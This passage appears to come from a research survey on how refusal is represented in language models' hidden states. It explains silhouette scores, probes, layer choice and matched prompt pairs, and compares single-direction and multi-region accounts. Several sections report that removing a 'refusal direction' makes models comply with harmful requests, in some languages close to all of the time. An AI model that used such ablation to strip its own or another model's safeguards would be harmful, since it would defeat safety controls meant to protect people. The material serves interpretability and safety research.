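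Adding (0, 6) and (1, 6) to the refused group cuts the average silhouette score to 0.25. The score for (4, 1) falls to −0.23, because it is now closer on average to the answered prompts than to the other refused ones. A straight line still separates refused from answered prompts, but the silhouette score measures whether each group is compact, and a group can be spread out even when a boundary separates it perfectly. If the researcher treats the two added points as a separate group, the average rises to 0.55, so by this measure the example has two regions of refusal. By a common rule of thumb, averages above 0.5 are reasonable and those between 0.25 and 0.5 are weak. High scores are harder to reach in spaces with many dimensions, where distances tend to be more alike.

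The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule gives a prompt the majority label of the *k* labelled prompts closest to it. It uses no centroid or straight boundary, so it can handle regions of any shape, but a small region needs a small *k*. The nearest neighbour of the prompt at (0, 6) is the refused prompt at (1, 6), so the rule correctly predicts a refusal with *k* = 1. With *k* = 3, the other two neighbours are answered prompts, so the rule wrongly predicts an answer.

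A variant measures the distance to each group separately. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu used it on a small Llama model to test whether replies to harmful prompts could be separated into refusals and compliance. The groups were answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and replies that complied with harmful prompts. For each reply, Xu averaged the distances to the five nearest members of each group. On held-out data, the method ranked a compliant reply as more compliant than a refusal 96% of the time.

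Turning that ranking into a yes-or-no decision worked less well. The reported accuracy of 88.3% and the other published scores imply that the rule correctly identified 13 of the 14 compliant replies but mislabelled 27 of the 226 refusals as compliant. Always guessing "refused" would have been right 94% of the time. On average, the compliant replies were about as close to the refused group (a distance of 2.91) as to their own (2.98). Group size may be part of the reason, because a reply is more likely to have five close neighbours in a larger group, and the refused group had 526 reference points while the compliant group had 33.

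A logistic-regression probe draws a straight boundary by fitting the labels directly. It computes a score, w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and converts the score into a probability of refusal:

P(refused) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The boundary lies where the probability is 0.5. When a straight line can separate the groups perfectly, larger weights always improve the fit, so programs penalize large weights.

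The strength of this penalty affects the direction of w. For the eight original prompts, a very strong penalty turns w towards r, while a very weak one turns it towards (1, 0), which is 18 degrees from r. With the very weak penalty, the boundary is x = 3, the line that stays as far as possible from the closest prompts on each side. Two researchers who use different penalties could therefore report different refusal directions for the same hidden states.

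A probe's accuracy measures how well a straight boundary can recover the label from the hidden states, not whether the model uses that information when it replies. Accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Maskey and colleagues trained probes at each layer to tell over-refusals from answered prompts, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Their data had 48 over-refusals and 157 answered prompts, so a probe that always predicted "answered" would be right 77% of the time.

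### Choosing a layer and a token

All these measurements start from one hidden state per prompt. Researchers often choose its layer and token position by computing r at many combinations of the two and keeping the combination that scores best.

Maskey and colleagues score each layer by the gap between the two groups' average projections. In the example, the refused prompts average 15.5 and the answered ones 5.5, a gap of 10. The gap equals the squared length of r whenever r comes from the same prompts, as it does here, so it only measures how far apart the centroids are. Doubling every coordinate would quadruple the gap without making the groups easier to tell apart. Maskey and colleagues lessen this problem by taking the hidden states after a normalisation step, which puts different layers on a more similar scale. Their gap peaked at layers 11 and 17, and they used layer 11. Their silhouette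 score for tasks peaked at layer 12, so the best layer depends on the measure.

Xu divides the squared distance between the centroids by the spread within the groups, so the overall scale cancels out. If the spread is the average squared distance of the points from their own centroid, the eight original prompts score 10 / 2.5 = 4. Adding the two extra prompts lowers the score to about 0.9. Xu's model separated refusals from compliant replies best at layer 9, where the score was 0.275.

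The choice of token also matters. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* considers the template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Xu averages over the first eight tokens of the reply. These may already include "I can't", in which case the hidden states partly reflect the words of the refusal. A map made this way describes replies and can't show whether the model was already going to refuse before it began writing.

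Trying many candidates makes the best one look better than it is. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidates. Suppose each candidate labels 64 prompts by coin toss. A typical candidate gets 32 right, but the best of 160 independent candidates usually gets 42 or 43, or about two-thirds. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

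A careful study therefore needs three sets of prompts: one to compute r at each layer and token, one to choose among the candidates, and one to test the chosen direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for the first step, and 32 of each for the second. It compares candidates by how much adding or removing each one changes refusals while leaving other behaviour mostly intact. Some of the final tests draw on the same collections as these first two sets, but the study filters the sets so that they share no prompts with the tests.

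The sets also need to differ in more than exact wording. If near-copies of a prompt appear in two sets, the held-out score partly measures how well the method recognises that prompt. Holding out a whole topic or task gives a harder test. In the example, the two prompts at the top of the map would fail this harder test.

### Matched pairs

Refused and answered prompts usually differ in many ways besides the reply, and r mixes all those differences together. Matched pairs reduce this problem. The two prompts in each pair differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?".

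The eight original prompts could be four such pairs, because moving each answered prompt by (3, 1) gives a refused one. For example, (1, 0) becomes (4, 1) and (2, 2) becomes (5, 3). The average of these four differences is (3, 1), which equals the difference between the centroids. The two are equal whenever each pair has one refused and one answered prompt. Pairing doesn't change the formula for r, but it controls what goes into the averages and shows whether individual pairs differ in the same direction or only on average.

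The two extra refused prompts have no partners, so we can't tell from this example why r turned. Suppose their partners were at (−3, 5) and (−2, 5), and the model answered both. All six pairs would then differ by (3, 1), so r would be (3, 1) again. The 36-degree turn would have come from comparing refusals on two topics with answers on only one. But the midpoint boundary would still misplace (0, 6) and (2, 2). No other threshold on r would fix both, because the answered prompt at (2, 2) scores 8 and the refused prompt at (0, 6) scores 6, so refusals on different topics can share a direction and still need different boundaries.

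Researchers can vary either the text in a prompt or the task applied to it. XSTest, the source of some of the texts Maskey and colleagues used, contrasts safe prompts with unsafe ones. In a larger set of 3,725 prompts, Maskey and colleagues placed texts in twelve tasks, and the model refused some texts in one task but not in another. The wording of the text can't explain this change because it stayed the same, though the wording of the task might.

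Pairing a refused prompt with an answered one also allows a causal test. Maskey and colleagues copied the output of one attention head, a small part of a layer's attention step, from the answered prompt's run into the refused prompt's run at the last token. Even the most influential heads changed the reply in only 3 of 49 over-refusals. The researchers suggest the decision is spread over many parts of the model, though swapping one head's output at one token might also be too small a change to affect the reply.

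### Margins and prompts on the wrong side

The margin of a prompt is its distance from the boundary. It equals the prompt's projection minus the boundary's value, all divided by the length of r. For (4, 1), the margin is (13 − 10.5)/3.16, or about 0.79. If distances on the wrong side of the boundary count as negative, (1, 6) has a margin of −0.47 and (0, 6) has −1.42.

A boundary can separate every prompt correctly and still have a very small margin. Both midpoint boundaries separate the prompts used to compute them, but the smallest margin is 0.79 for the first and only 0.02 for the second, again at (4, 1). A different line, 5x + 4y = 21, separates all ten prompts with a margin of at least 0.47. If the ten prompts are typical, this line is less likely to misclassify a slightly different prompt.

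Margins depend on the scale of the hidden states, so a margin of 0.5 at one layer isn't directly comparable to 0.5 at another. Dividing margins by the spread of the scores within each group helps correct for this. If the boundary reflects what makes the model refuse, prompts near it should be the ones that the model refuses on some runs and answers on others. A plot of refusal rate against margin would test this.

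When a prompt lies on the wrong side of the boundary, the first thing to check is its label, by running the prompt again and reading the replies. If the model consistently refuses it, the next step is to look at its neighbours. Isolated errors with small margins suggest a slightly misplaced boundary or noisy data. The errors at (0, 6) and (1, 6) are close together and far from the other refused prompts, which suggests a kind of refusal that the original sample missed. Alternatively, the chosen layer or token may not show what the two groups of refusals have in common.

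### Points that no prompt produces

It is tempting to look for the boundary by moving in a straight line from an answered prompt's hidden state to a refused one's. The points on the line are

h(t) = (1 − t) × h(answered) + t × h(refused),

with t running from 0 to 1. A researcher can put any of these states into a running model and note where the reply changes. But most of them are states that the model would never compute from a prompt.

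One reason is that prompts consist of separate tokens. No prompt is halfway between "kill a process" and "kill a person" in the way that 1.5 is halfway between 1 and 2. The number of possible prompts up to any fixed length is finite, and each produces one hidden state at the final token in a given layer. A line between two different states has infinitely many points, so nearly all of them match no prompt within that length. Every point on the line could still be close to a state that some prompt produces.

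A stronger reason is that hidden states may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two points on such a surface can leave it. Suppose every state lies on a circle of radius 1. The point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is about 0.71 from the centre, so no prompt could produce it. Something similar can happen when normalisation gives all hidden states roughly the same length.

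Even two refused prompts can have an uncertain area between them. The midpoint of the refused prompts at (0, 6) and (4, 1) is (2, 3.5). The first boundary predicts an answer there, the second predicts a refusal, and the model answered the nearest tested prompt, at (2, 2). Putting the model in the state at (2, 3.5) would show how it responds, but not whether any prompt produces that state. To find where refusals begin among real prompts, the researcher has to change the wording a little at a time and run each version.

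## The view that refusal is a single direction

Chat models refuse requests for bomb recipes, phishing emails and defamatory articles, which have little in common except that they could hurt someone. According to the single-direction view, all of these requests shift the model's hidden states in the same direction, and that shift leads to the refusal. The view comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024).

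Arditi and colleagues first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and other components that produce refusals. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they turned to features, which are properties that a model represents as directions in its hidden states. They hypothesized that early layers represent individual words and later layers represent more abstract properties of the request. Many kinds of harmful request would then activate one intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", which would make the model refuse regardless of the topic.

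If every refusal depends on a single direction, removing that direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

### Changing one coordinate

Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from three existing collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed the refusal direction as the difference between the two groups' centroids, at a layer and token chosen with separate prompts. In early experiments they averaged over 512 instructions of each kind, but 32 also gave good results. The direction therefore seems easy to estimate, at least from prompts of similar origin.

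To add the feature, Arditi and colleagues raised its level on harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones, and the models began to refuse. One model declined to list five books on machine learning because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Another reply called the use of game elements in education inappropriate because games can be addictive. These invented reasons suggest that the direction represents something like "this is harmful" as well as "decline". The researchers make no claim about what it represents, and allow that people may not be able to interpret it.

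Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions, across model families and sizes. A reply without a refusal phrase can still be useless or harmless, so the researchers also ran a safety classifier on the new replies. It rated many of them unsafe, which showed that the models had started to comply and hadn't just changed their wording.

The interventions are much better evidence than a cluster plot, because the prompt stays the same and only the coordinate changes, so the prompt's topic, wording and source can't explain the change in the reply. Arditi and colleagues also made cluster plots, in which the first principal component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts in the middle and later layers. They took this as strong evidence for a single dimension. But the two groups of prompts came from different collections and differed in style as well as harmfulness,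 and the plots can't show which difference the separation reflects.

Adding the direction makes the model write fluent refusals, with reasons. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause this, though it might explain why removing the direction stops refusals.

### A region as one side of a threshold

On this view, the refusal region is everything beyond a threshold on one coordinate. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the model refuses a prompt with hidden state h when

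r̂·h > c,

where c is the threshold. In the earlier example with two numbers per hidden state, r was (3, 1) and the midpoint boundary gave the rule 3x + y > 10.5. Adding r to the answered prompt at (1, 0) moves it to (4, 1) and raises its score from 3 to 13, so the model should now refuse. Removing r gives every prompt a score of 0, so the model should answer them all.

A region of this shape has no centre and no outer edge, so a prompt's distance from the centroid of the refusals doesn't determine whether the model refuses it. Moving at right angles to r doesn't change the score. For example, the points (4, 1) and (3, 4) both score 13, though they are more than 3 units apart. Requests about weapons and requests about fraud could form separate clusters on a map and still belong to the same region, so a map with several clusters of refusals doesn't refute the view.

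An answered prompt directly between two refused ones would refute this view. The score of a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so if both ends are above the threshold, the midpoint is too. In the example, the model refused the prompts at (0, 6) and (4, 1). If refusal depends on a single threshold along any one direction, the model must also refuse at their midpoint, (2, 3.5). Real prompts rarely lie exactly between two others, so the view is hard to refute from a map alone.

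In a weaker version of the view, there is still a single direction, but the threshold, or where prompts fall relative to it, can vary with the kind of prompt. Translating requests is one way to test this, because it changes all the words but keeps the meaning roughly the same.

### The same direction in other languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the 572 harmful test prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. After the researchers removed the refusal direction they had computed from English prompts alone, compliance rose substantially in all the languages, including those with other scripts.

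Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as removing the English one, usually bringing compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful prompts in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

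Even if the direction is the same, models refuse less often in some languages, which the researchers attribute to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. On their PCA plots, the harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones, as expected on a threshold account. They also took the average difference between the harmful prompts the model answered and those it refused. Shifting the answered prompts toward the refused ones by this difference made the model refuse nearly all of them, while the reverse shift got only 20 to 70% of the refused prompts answered. A threshold could produce this imbalance if the answered prompts lie just short of it and the refused ones are spread widely beyond it.

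But separation can't be the whole explanation. In Llama, the silhouette score for harmful against harmless prompts was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. The two groups were further apart in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The silhouette score doesn't measure which side of the threshold the groups are on, so both Yoruba groups may be on the side where the model answers. Projecting the Yoruba prompts onto the English refusal direction would test this.

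Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for training models. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the model answered, before any change and after removing the refusal direction extracted from each source language.

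| Language of the prompts | Before | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English direction reduced refusals in every language tested, by more than 80% even in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model refused little to begin with. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction was much less effective, and neither removal increased compliance in the direction's own language. Ivanova concludes that these two directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems slightly too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and raised it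 almost sevenfold in English.

These failures may reflect the method more than the model. In Bashkir and Tajik, Qwen refused only about one harmful prompt in ten, so there were few refusals from which to extract a direction. The Bashkir direction was also almost at right angles to the English one at the layer where Ivanova extracted it, but more similar to it several layers later. Still, the study covers only one model, and its machine translations are hardest to verify in Bashkir. It supports the narrower claim that a direction transfers well if it comes from a language in which the model usually refuses harmful prompts.

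### Refusals before safety training

Base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, also refuse some harmful instructions. In tests from 2024, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% of 100 harmful instructions on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless instructions. These results suggest that the refusal direction may exist before safety training.

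In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing the direction almost eliminated its refusals. In these two cases, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had. This is evidence for the single-direction view, because the same direction controls refusal in both the base and chat versions.

LLaMA 1 doesn't fit this pattern. Removing the direction barely changed how often the base model refused. Adding the base model's own direction produced more refusals, but often of a different kind, in which the model claimed it didn't understand or couldn't help. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, refused less when its own direction was removed, but not when the base model's was.

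The difference may come from the training data. Qwen and Gemma learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, which could include ChatGPT's refusals, while LLaMA 1's web text is older. If so, the newer models' refusal behavior could partly be an imitation of ChatGPT rather than a natural feature of language models. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, so the comparison can't establish that the training data caused the difference.

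### Allowing for more than one dimension

Arditi and colleagues subtract one centroid from another, which always gives exactly one direction, however many kinds of refusal went into the average. Their method therefore couldn't have found a second direction, even if one existed. A fairer test would let the number of directions vary.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using one, two, three or five directions at a time. They call a behavior "t-dim steerable" if control improves as directions are added up to t and then levels off, both for inducing the behavior and for suppressing it. A reply counted as a success only if it was also coherent, so that incoherent output from a damaged model would not be mistaken for control.

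For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more brought little or no improvement. This is the best evidence so far for the single-direction view, because the experiment could have contradicted it. But each setting had only 50 test prompts, so the experiment could have missed a small effect from a second direction.

The same experiment also shows that a direction can be enough to control refusal without fully describing it. Wang and colleagues extracted directions in three ways, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. One method was PCA on the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is the usual refusal direction, so its leading direction can point somewhere quite different. If that direction controls refusal just as well, the usual one is only one of several possible controls.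 In its summary of *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, describes infinite families of directions that can each control refusal.

The interventions show that refusals of harmful requests depend on something a single coordinate can switch on or off. The model may still represent different kinds of harm, or different reasons for declining, in other dimensions.

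Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. The directions from harmful requests did not fully control these refusals, and neither did five directions computed specifically for them. But those five came from the ends of complete replies, while the directions from harmful requests came from prompts alone, so part of the contrast may come from the method. Detecting a dangerous request is also a different task from following an instruction to refuse.

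Joad and colleagues point out that even without such instructions, models refuse for different reasons, in different domains and in different styles. Tests on harmful requests alone can't show whether one direction controls all these refusals. Arditi and colleagues also caution that larger models, or models with different training, may not follow the same pattern. The experiments described here all used open models, most of them small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

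## The view that refusal occupies several regions

A model may refuse to write malware, to translate an offensive sentence even when the translation would be harmless, and to answer questions about people who don't exist. According to the several-regions view, the hidden states behind these refusals lie in different places, each with its own direction, rather than all lying beyond one threshold along a single direction.

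### Concept cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looks for refusal directions by their effects instead of by comparing centroids. A direction has to pass two tests. Adding more of it must make the model steadily more likely to refuse, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones nearly unchanged. The search starts from a random direction, measures how far it falls short on both tests, adjusts it slightly and repeats.

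To look for many directions at once, Wollschläger and colleagues search for a set of directions b₁, ..., b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + ... + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

also passes both tests. The set of all these mixtures is a concept cone. If b₁ is one step right on graph paper and b₂ is one step up, the cone contains those two arrows and every arrow between them. Negative weights aren't allowed, because they would reverse a direction's effect.

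In seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the search found cones of up to five dimensions, but their quality declined gradually as the number of dimensions rose. Among 256 directions sampled from each cone, the weakest became much less effective at suppressing refusal, and this happened sooner in the smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the cone was clearly worse with five dimensions than with four.

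A cone is one continuous range of directions, so finding one doesn't show that refusals occupy separate regions, or even rule out a single threshold. In the earlier example with two numbers per hidden state, the model refused any prompt with 3x + y above 10.5, and the four original refused prompts scored between 13 and 18. The directions (2, 5) and (5, −2) are at right angles, and adding enough of either one makes the model refuse any prompt. Removing (2, 5) lowers the four refused prompts' scores to at most 10.3, and removing (5, −2) lowers them to at most 9.5, so the model would answer all four in either case. Every mixture of the two directions has the same effects. This model has a two-dimensional cone but only one rule for refusing, because both directions contribute to the same score.

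If refusal depends on a single threshold, adding a direction is an easy test, because any direction that raises the score will cause a refusal if enough of it is added. Removing a direction is a harder test, because the remaining score has to fall below the threshold. This fits the results for the Qwen models, where almost all directions in the larger cones could still induce refusals but many suppressed them poorly.

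The search was also narrow because it adjusted every direction to reproduce the same fixed set of example replies, which the researchers had generated by adding or removing the usual centroid-difference direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The cones therefore show several ways to switch one kind of refusal on and off, but they can't show whether other kinds of refusal lie elsewhere.

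### Directions at right angles that still interact

Removing one direction from a hidden state doesn't change the state's coordinate along a perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can change that coordinate at later layers, because they use the whole hidden state to compute what they add to it. Suppose the state is (4, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 5). If we remove the first coordinate beforehand, the state becomes (0, 1) and the next layer adds 0, so the second coordinate ends up at 1 instead of 5.

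Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal and was at right angles to the usual one. They removed each in turn while models read harmful prompts, and each removal weakened the other direction in later layers. Counting directions at right angles to each other can therefore include the same mechanism more than once.

They propose a stricter criterion called representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the other direction unchanged at every layer. In practice, the search for such directions penalizes changes over the first 90% of layers, so the independence is approximate.

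The search found several such directions, each independent of the usual direction and of those found before it. Later ones tended to suppress refusal less well, but all did better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more worked better than removing the usual direction alone. Combining centroid differences from several layers did not produce a similar gain. The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

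This is stronger evidence than the cones, but the criterion doesn't establish the conclusion. Representational independence means that two directions don't affect each other. They could still contribute to the same decision, as (2, 5) and (5, −2) do in the example, and removing both would lower the score further than removing one. A single threshold would therefore also produce a cumulative effect.

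### One direction per topic

Winninger (2025), in *Research note*, looked for several directions by first grouping prompts by topic. He merged five collections into 1,271 harmful prompts, turned each into 768 numbers with a text encoder, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. A language model named the clusters ("explosive creation" is one) and wrote a harmless counterpart for each prompt. Winninger then computed a centroid difference for each cluster. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with one another, which he takes to confirm that they occupy different parts of a refusal subspace.

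A fuller version of the note, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports 74 topic categories and 12 directions but does not explain how the 74 became 12. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) generalise the centroid difference without sorting prompts by topic. They use self-organising maps, which spread several representative points over the harmful prompts and yield one direction per point.

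Winninger's other geometric argument is that different methods give different directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine similarity between them fell as low as 0.39. But methods can give different directions for the same prompts for reasons unrelated to kinds of refusal, such as a probe's penalty on large weights. Probes trained from different random starts also gave different directions. In reply to a reader's comment, Winninger attributes this largely to the small dataset of about 120 prompts, mostly on cybersecurity.

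His later study, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026), controls the prompts better. It uses 720 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, spread over four languages and filtered to balance the topics. Many of the harmless prompts keep the topic and sentence structure of their harmful partners, so that "hacking into a government database" becomes "securing a government database". The method fits a curved boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, finds the directions along which the prediction changes fastest, gives those directions more weight, and then repeats. This takes seconds on a laptop, while the search for a cone takes hours.

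The new study adds causal evidence that refusal occupies more than one dimension, at least in some models. In Qwen3 8B, removing one direction left most refusals in place, whichever method had produced it, and the model gave harmful answers to at most 23% of harmful prompts. Removing five raised the share to 73% with the new method and 37% with the topic-cluster directions. Removing up to ten random directions changed nothing, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. Model size alone can't explain why one direction wasn't enough, because Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusals with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, which may help explain the difference.

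In the opposite test, Winninger added each of the five directions to Qwen3 8B's hidden states on harmless prompts, and only the first reliably produced refusals. The second produced some but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth had no effect. So only the first direction clearly passes both tests that define a concept cone. Winninger says it's unclear what the subspace represents. The method learned from labels on the prompts, not the replies, so some of its directions may reflect harmfulness instead of refusal.

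Winninger also found that a straight boundary separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on a narrow, mostly English dataset, but did much worse on his more varied one. He takes this and an earlier UMAP study that found curved structure as signs that the geometry is complex. Faulty labels may explain part of the drop, since a safety classifier agreed with the varied dataset's labels for 91% of English pairs but only about 82% of multilingual ones.

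### Over-refusals inside their tasks

The cones and topic clusters both come from harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues give the several-regions view a better test by comparing refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, they find that only refusals of harmful requests share a direction across tasks. A single direction captures 79.7% of the set of task-by-task directions for these refusals, but only 46.9% for over-refusals.

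The positions of the prompts also support this view, because over-refusals lie within the clusters for their tasks (silhouette scores were 0.45 for grouping by task and at most 0.17 for grouping by behaviour within a task). At layer 17, the over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful refusals.

Maskey and colleagues also found that pooling the tasks makes refused and answered prompts look further apart than they are. Suppose that, along one coordinate, the answered prompts lie at 0 in one task and at 10 in another, and the refused prompts lie at 1 and 11. Within each task, the gap is 1. If three-quarters of the answered prompts come from the first task and three-quarters of the refused ones from the second, the pooled averages are 2.5 and 8.5. The gap is now 6, of which 5 comes from the difference between tasks.

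The same problem affects the cosine of 0.41. All 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, while 93 of the 157 answered prompts came from the other three tasks. Part of the over-refusal direction therefore reflects the difference between these two tasks and the other three.

The two refusal directions can also look more similar than they are, because both start from the centroid of the answered prompts. If three groups are equally far apart, their centroids form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from one corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5, even if the groups have nothing in common. A value of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal overlap. Because of the mix of tasks, it is also weak evidence that they differ.

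Maskey and colleagues repeated the analysis with twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals, although 155 of these came from one task, keyword identification. The similarity between the two directions was now 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. The table shows how much of each set of per-task directions a single direction captured.

| Model | Harmful refusals | Over-refusals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
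| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

The researchers describe the claim about over-refusal directions as established in Llama and weaker in the other two models. The claim about positions has better support, since tasks form clear clusters in all three models and refusals are only slightly displaced within them. Over-refusals can therefore occupy several regions and still share most of a direction, as they seem to in Gemma.

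### How topics and small samples lower a cosine

Low cosine similarity is the main geometric evidence that different refusals have different directions. But a direction computed from one topic also contains whatever else separates that topic's two groups of prompts. Suppose every refusal adds the same vector, (1, 0, 0), and each topic adds another, (0, 1.5, 0) for weapons and (0, 0, 1.5) for fraud. The computed directions are (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.31 even though their refusal component is identical. Winninger found about the same similarity between his clusters.

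In Winninger's first set of pairs, one harmful prompt asks how to create a bomb and its harmless partner asks how to create a website, so the difference between them includes explosives as well as refusal. Winninger points out that the directions have interpretable meanings linked to their clusters' topics, but leftover differences in topic would also produce such meanings.

Small samples lower the cosine too, because each centroid carries some random error. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for how much. If we split *n* harmful and *n* harmless prompts into random halves and compute a direction from each half, the expected similarity is about

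1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*.

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and ρ is the distance between the centroids divided by the typical spread of a group along one dimension. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts of each kind, Varshney measured values of ρ from 33 to 61, depending on the layer. From these values, the formula gives similarities of 0.978 to 0.994, which matched direct measurements almost exactly.

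Winninger's 1,271 prompts cover 74 categories, an average of about 17 per category. With Varshney's separations, two directions estimated from 17 prompts of each kind should still have a similarity of 0.86 to 0.95 if they differ only by noise. Noise alone would therefore not bring the figure down to 0.3, which favours the several-regions view. But Varshney's harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, which probably puts the groups further apart than pairs on similar topics would be. If Winninger's groups were about four to seven times closer together than Varshney's, noise alone would be enough to explain the 0.3.

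*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is plausible. The study compared directions from small samples with directions from 500 pairs across 36 datasets. Most datasets needed about 100 pairs to reach a similarity above 0.9. If squared error is inversely proportional to sample size, two directions from 17 pairs each would have a similarity of about 0.42 in a dataset that only just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs.

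Noise matters most for over-refusals, because κ depends on the square of the distance between the groups, and over-refusals lie close to answered prompts. If over-refusals and answered prompts were a third as far apart as Varshney's closest groups, two directions, each estimated from 20 prompts of each kind, would have an expected similarity of about 0.44 even if the true direction were the same. The original Llama data had 20 over-refusals for sentiment analysis and 28 for translation, so some of the difference between those two directions could be noise. There is evidence of separate directions only if the directions for two topics are clearly less similar than directions estimated from random halves of the same topic.

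### Matched prompts and the proponents' replies

Holding the topic constant is the best answer to the objection about topics. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. One prompt in each set asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another makes a comparable request that is unsafe or invades someone's privacy. Each of these two prompts has a slightly different control that a model should answer. They kept only the sets in which all six of their models refused the two problem prompts and answered both controls.

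When topic and format were matched, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.3 between Winninger's topic clusters and the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between their categories. The comparison is loose because these studies used different models and kinds of refusal, but it suggests that differences in topic and format account for much of the low similarity elsewhere. The 0.70 to 0.79 may itself be somewhat too high, because it comes from the layer where the two directions agreed best and because the two controls in each set resemble each other, which gives the directions nearly the same starting point.

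Proponents can reply that the directions still differ. At a similarity of 0.70, the part of each direction at right angles to their common direction is 39% as long as the direction itself, and at 0.79 it is 32%. A probe trained on safety refusals could recognise knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would be 50% accurate. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify the reason. This is a compromise between the two views, with one main direction and smaller ones for each kind of refusal.

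Proponents can also point to differences in behavior. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that the directions for harmful-request and self-reference refusals in Gemma-2-9B have a similarity of 0.25, and that removing either direction mainly affects its own kind of refusal.

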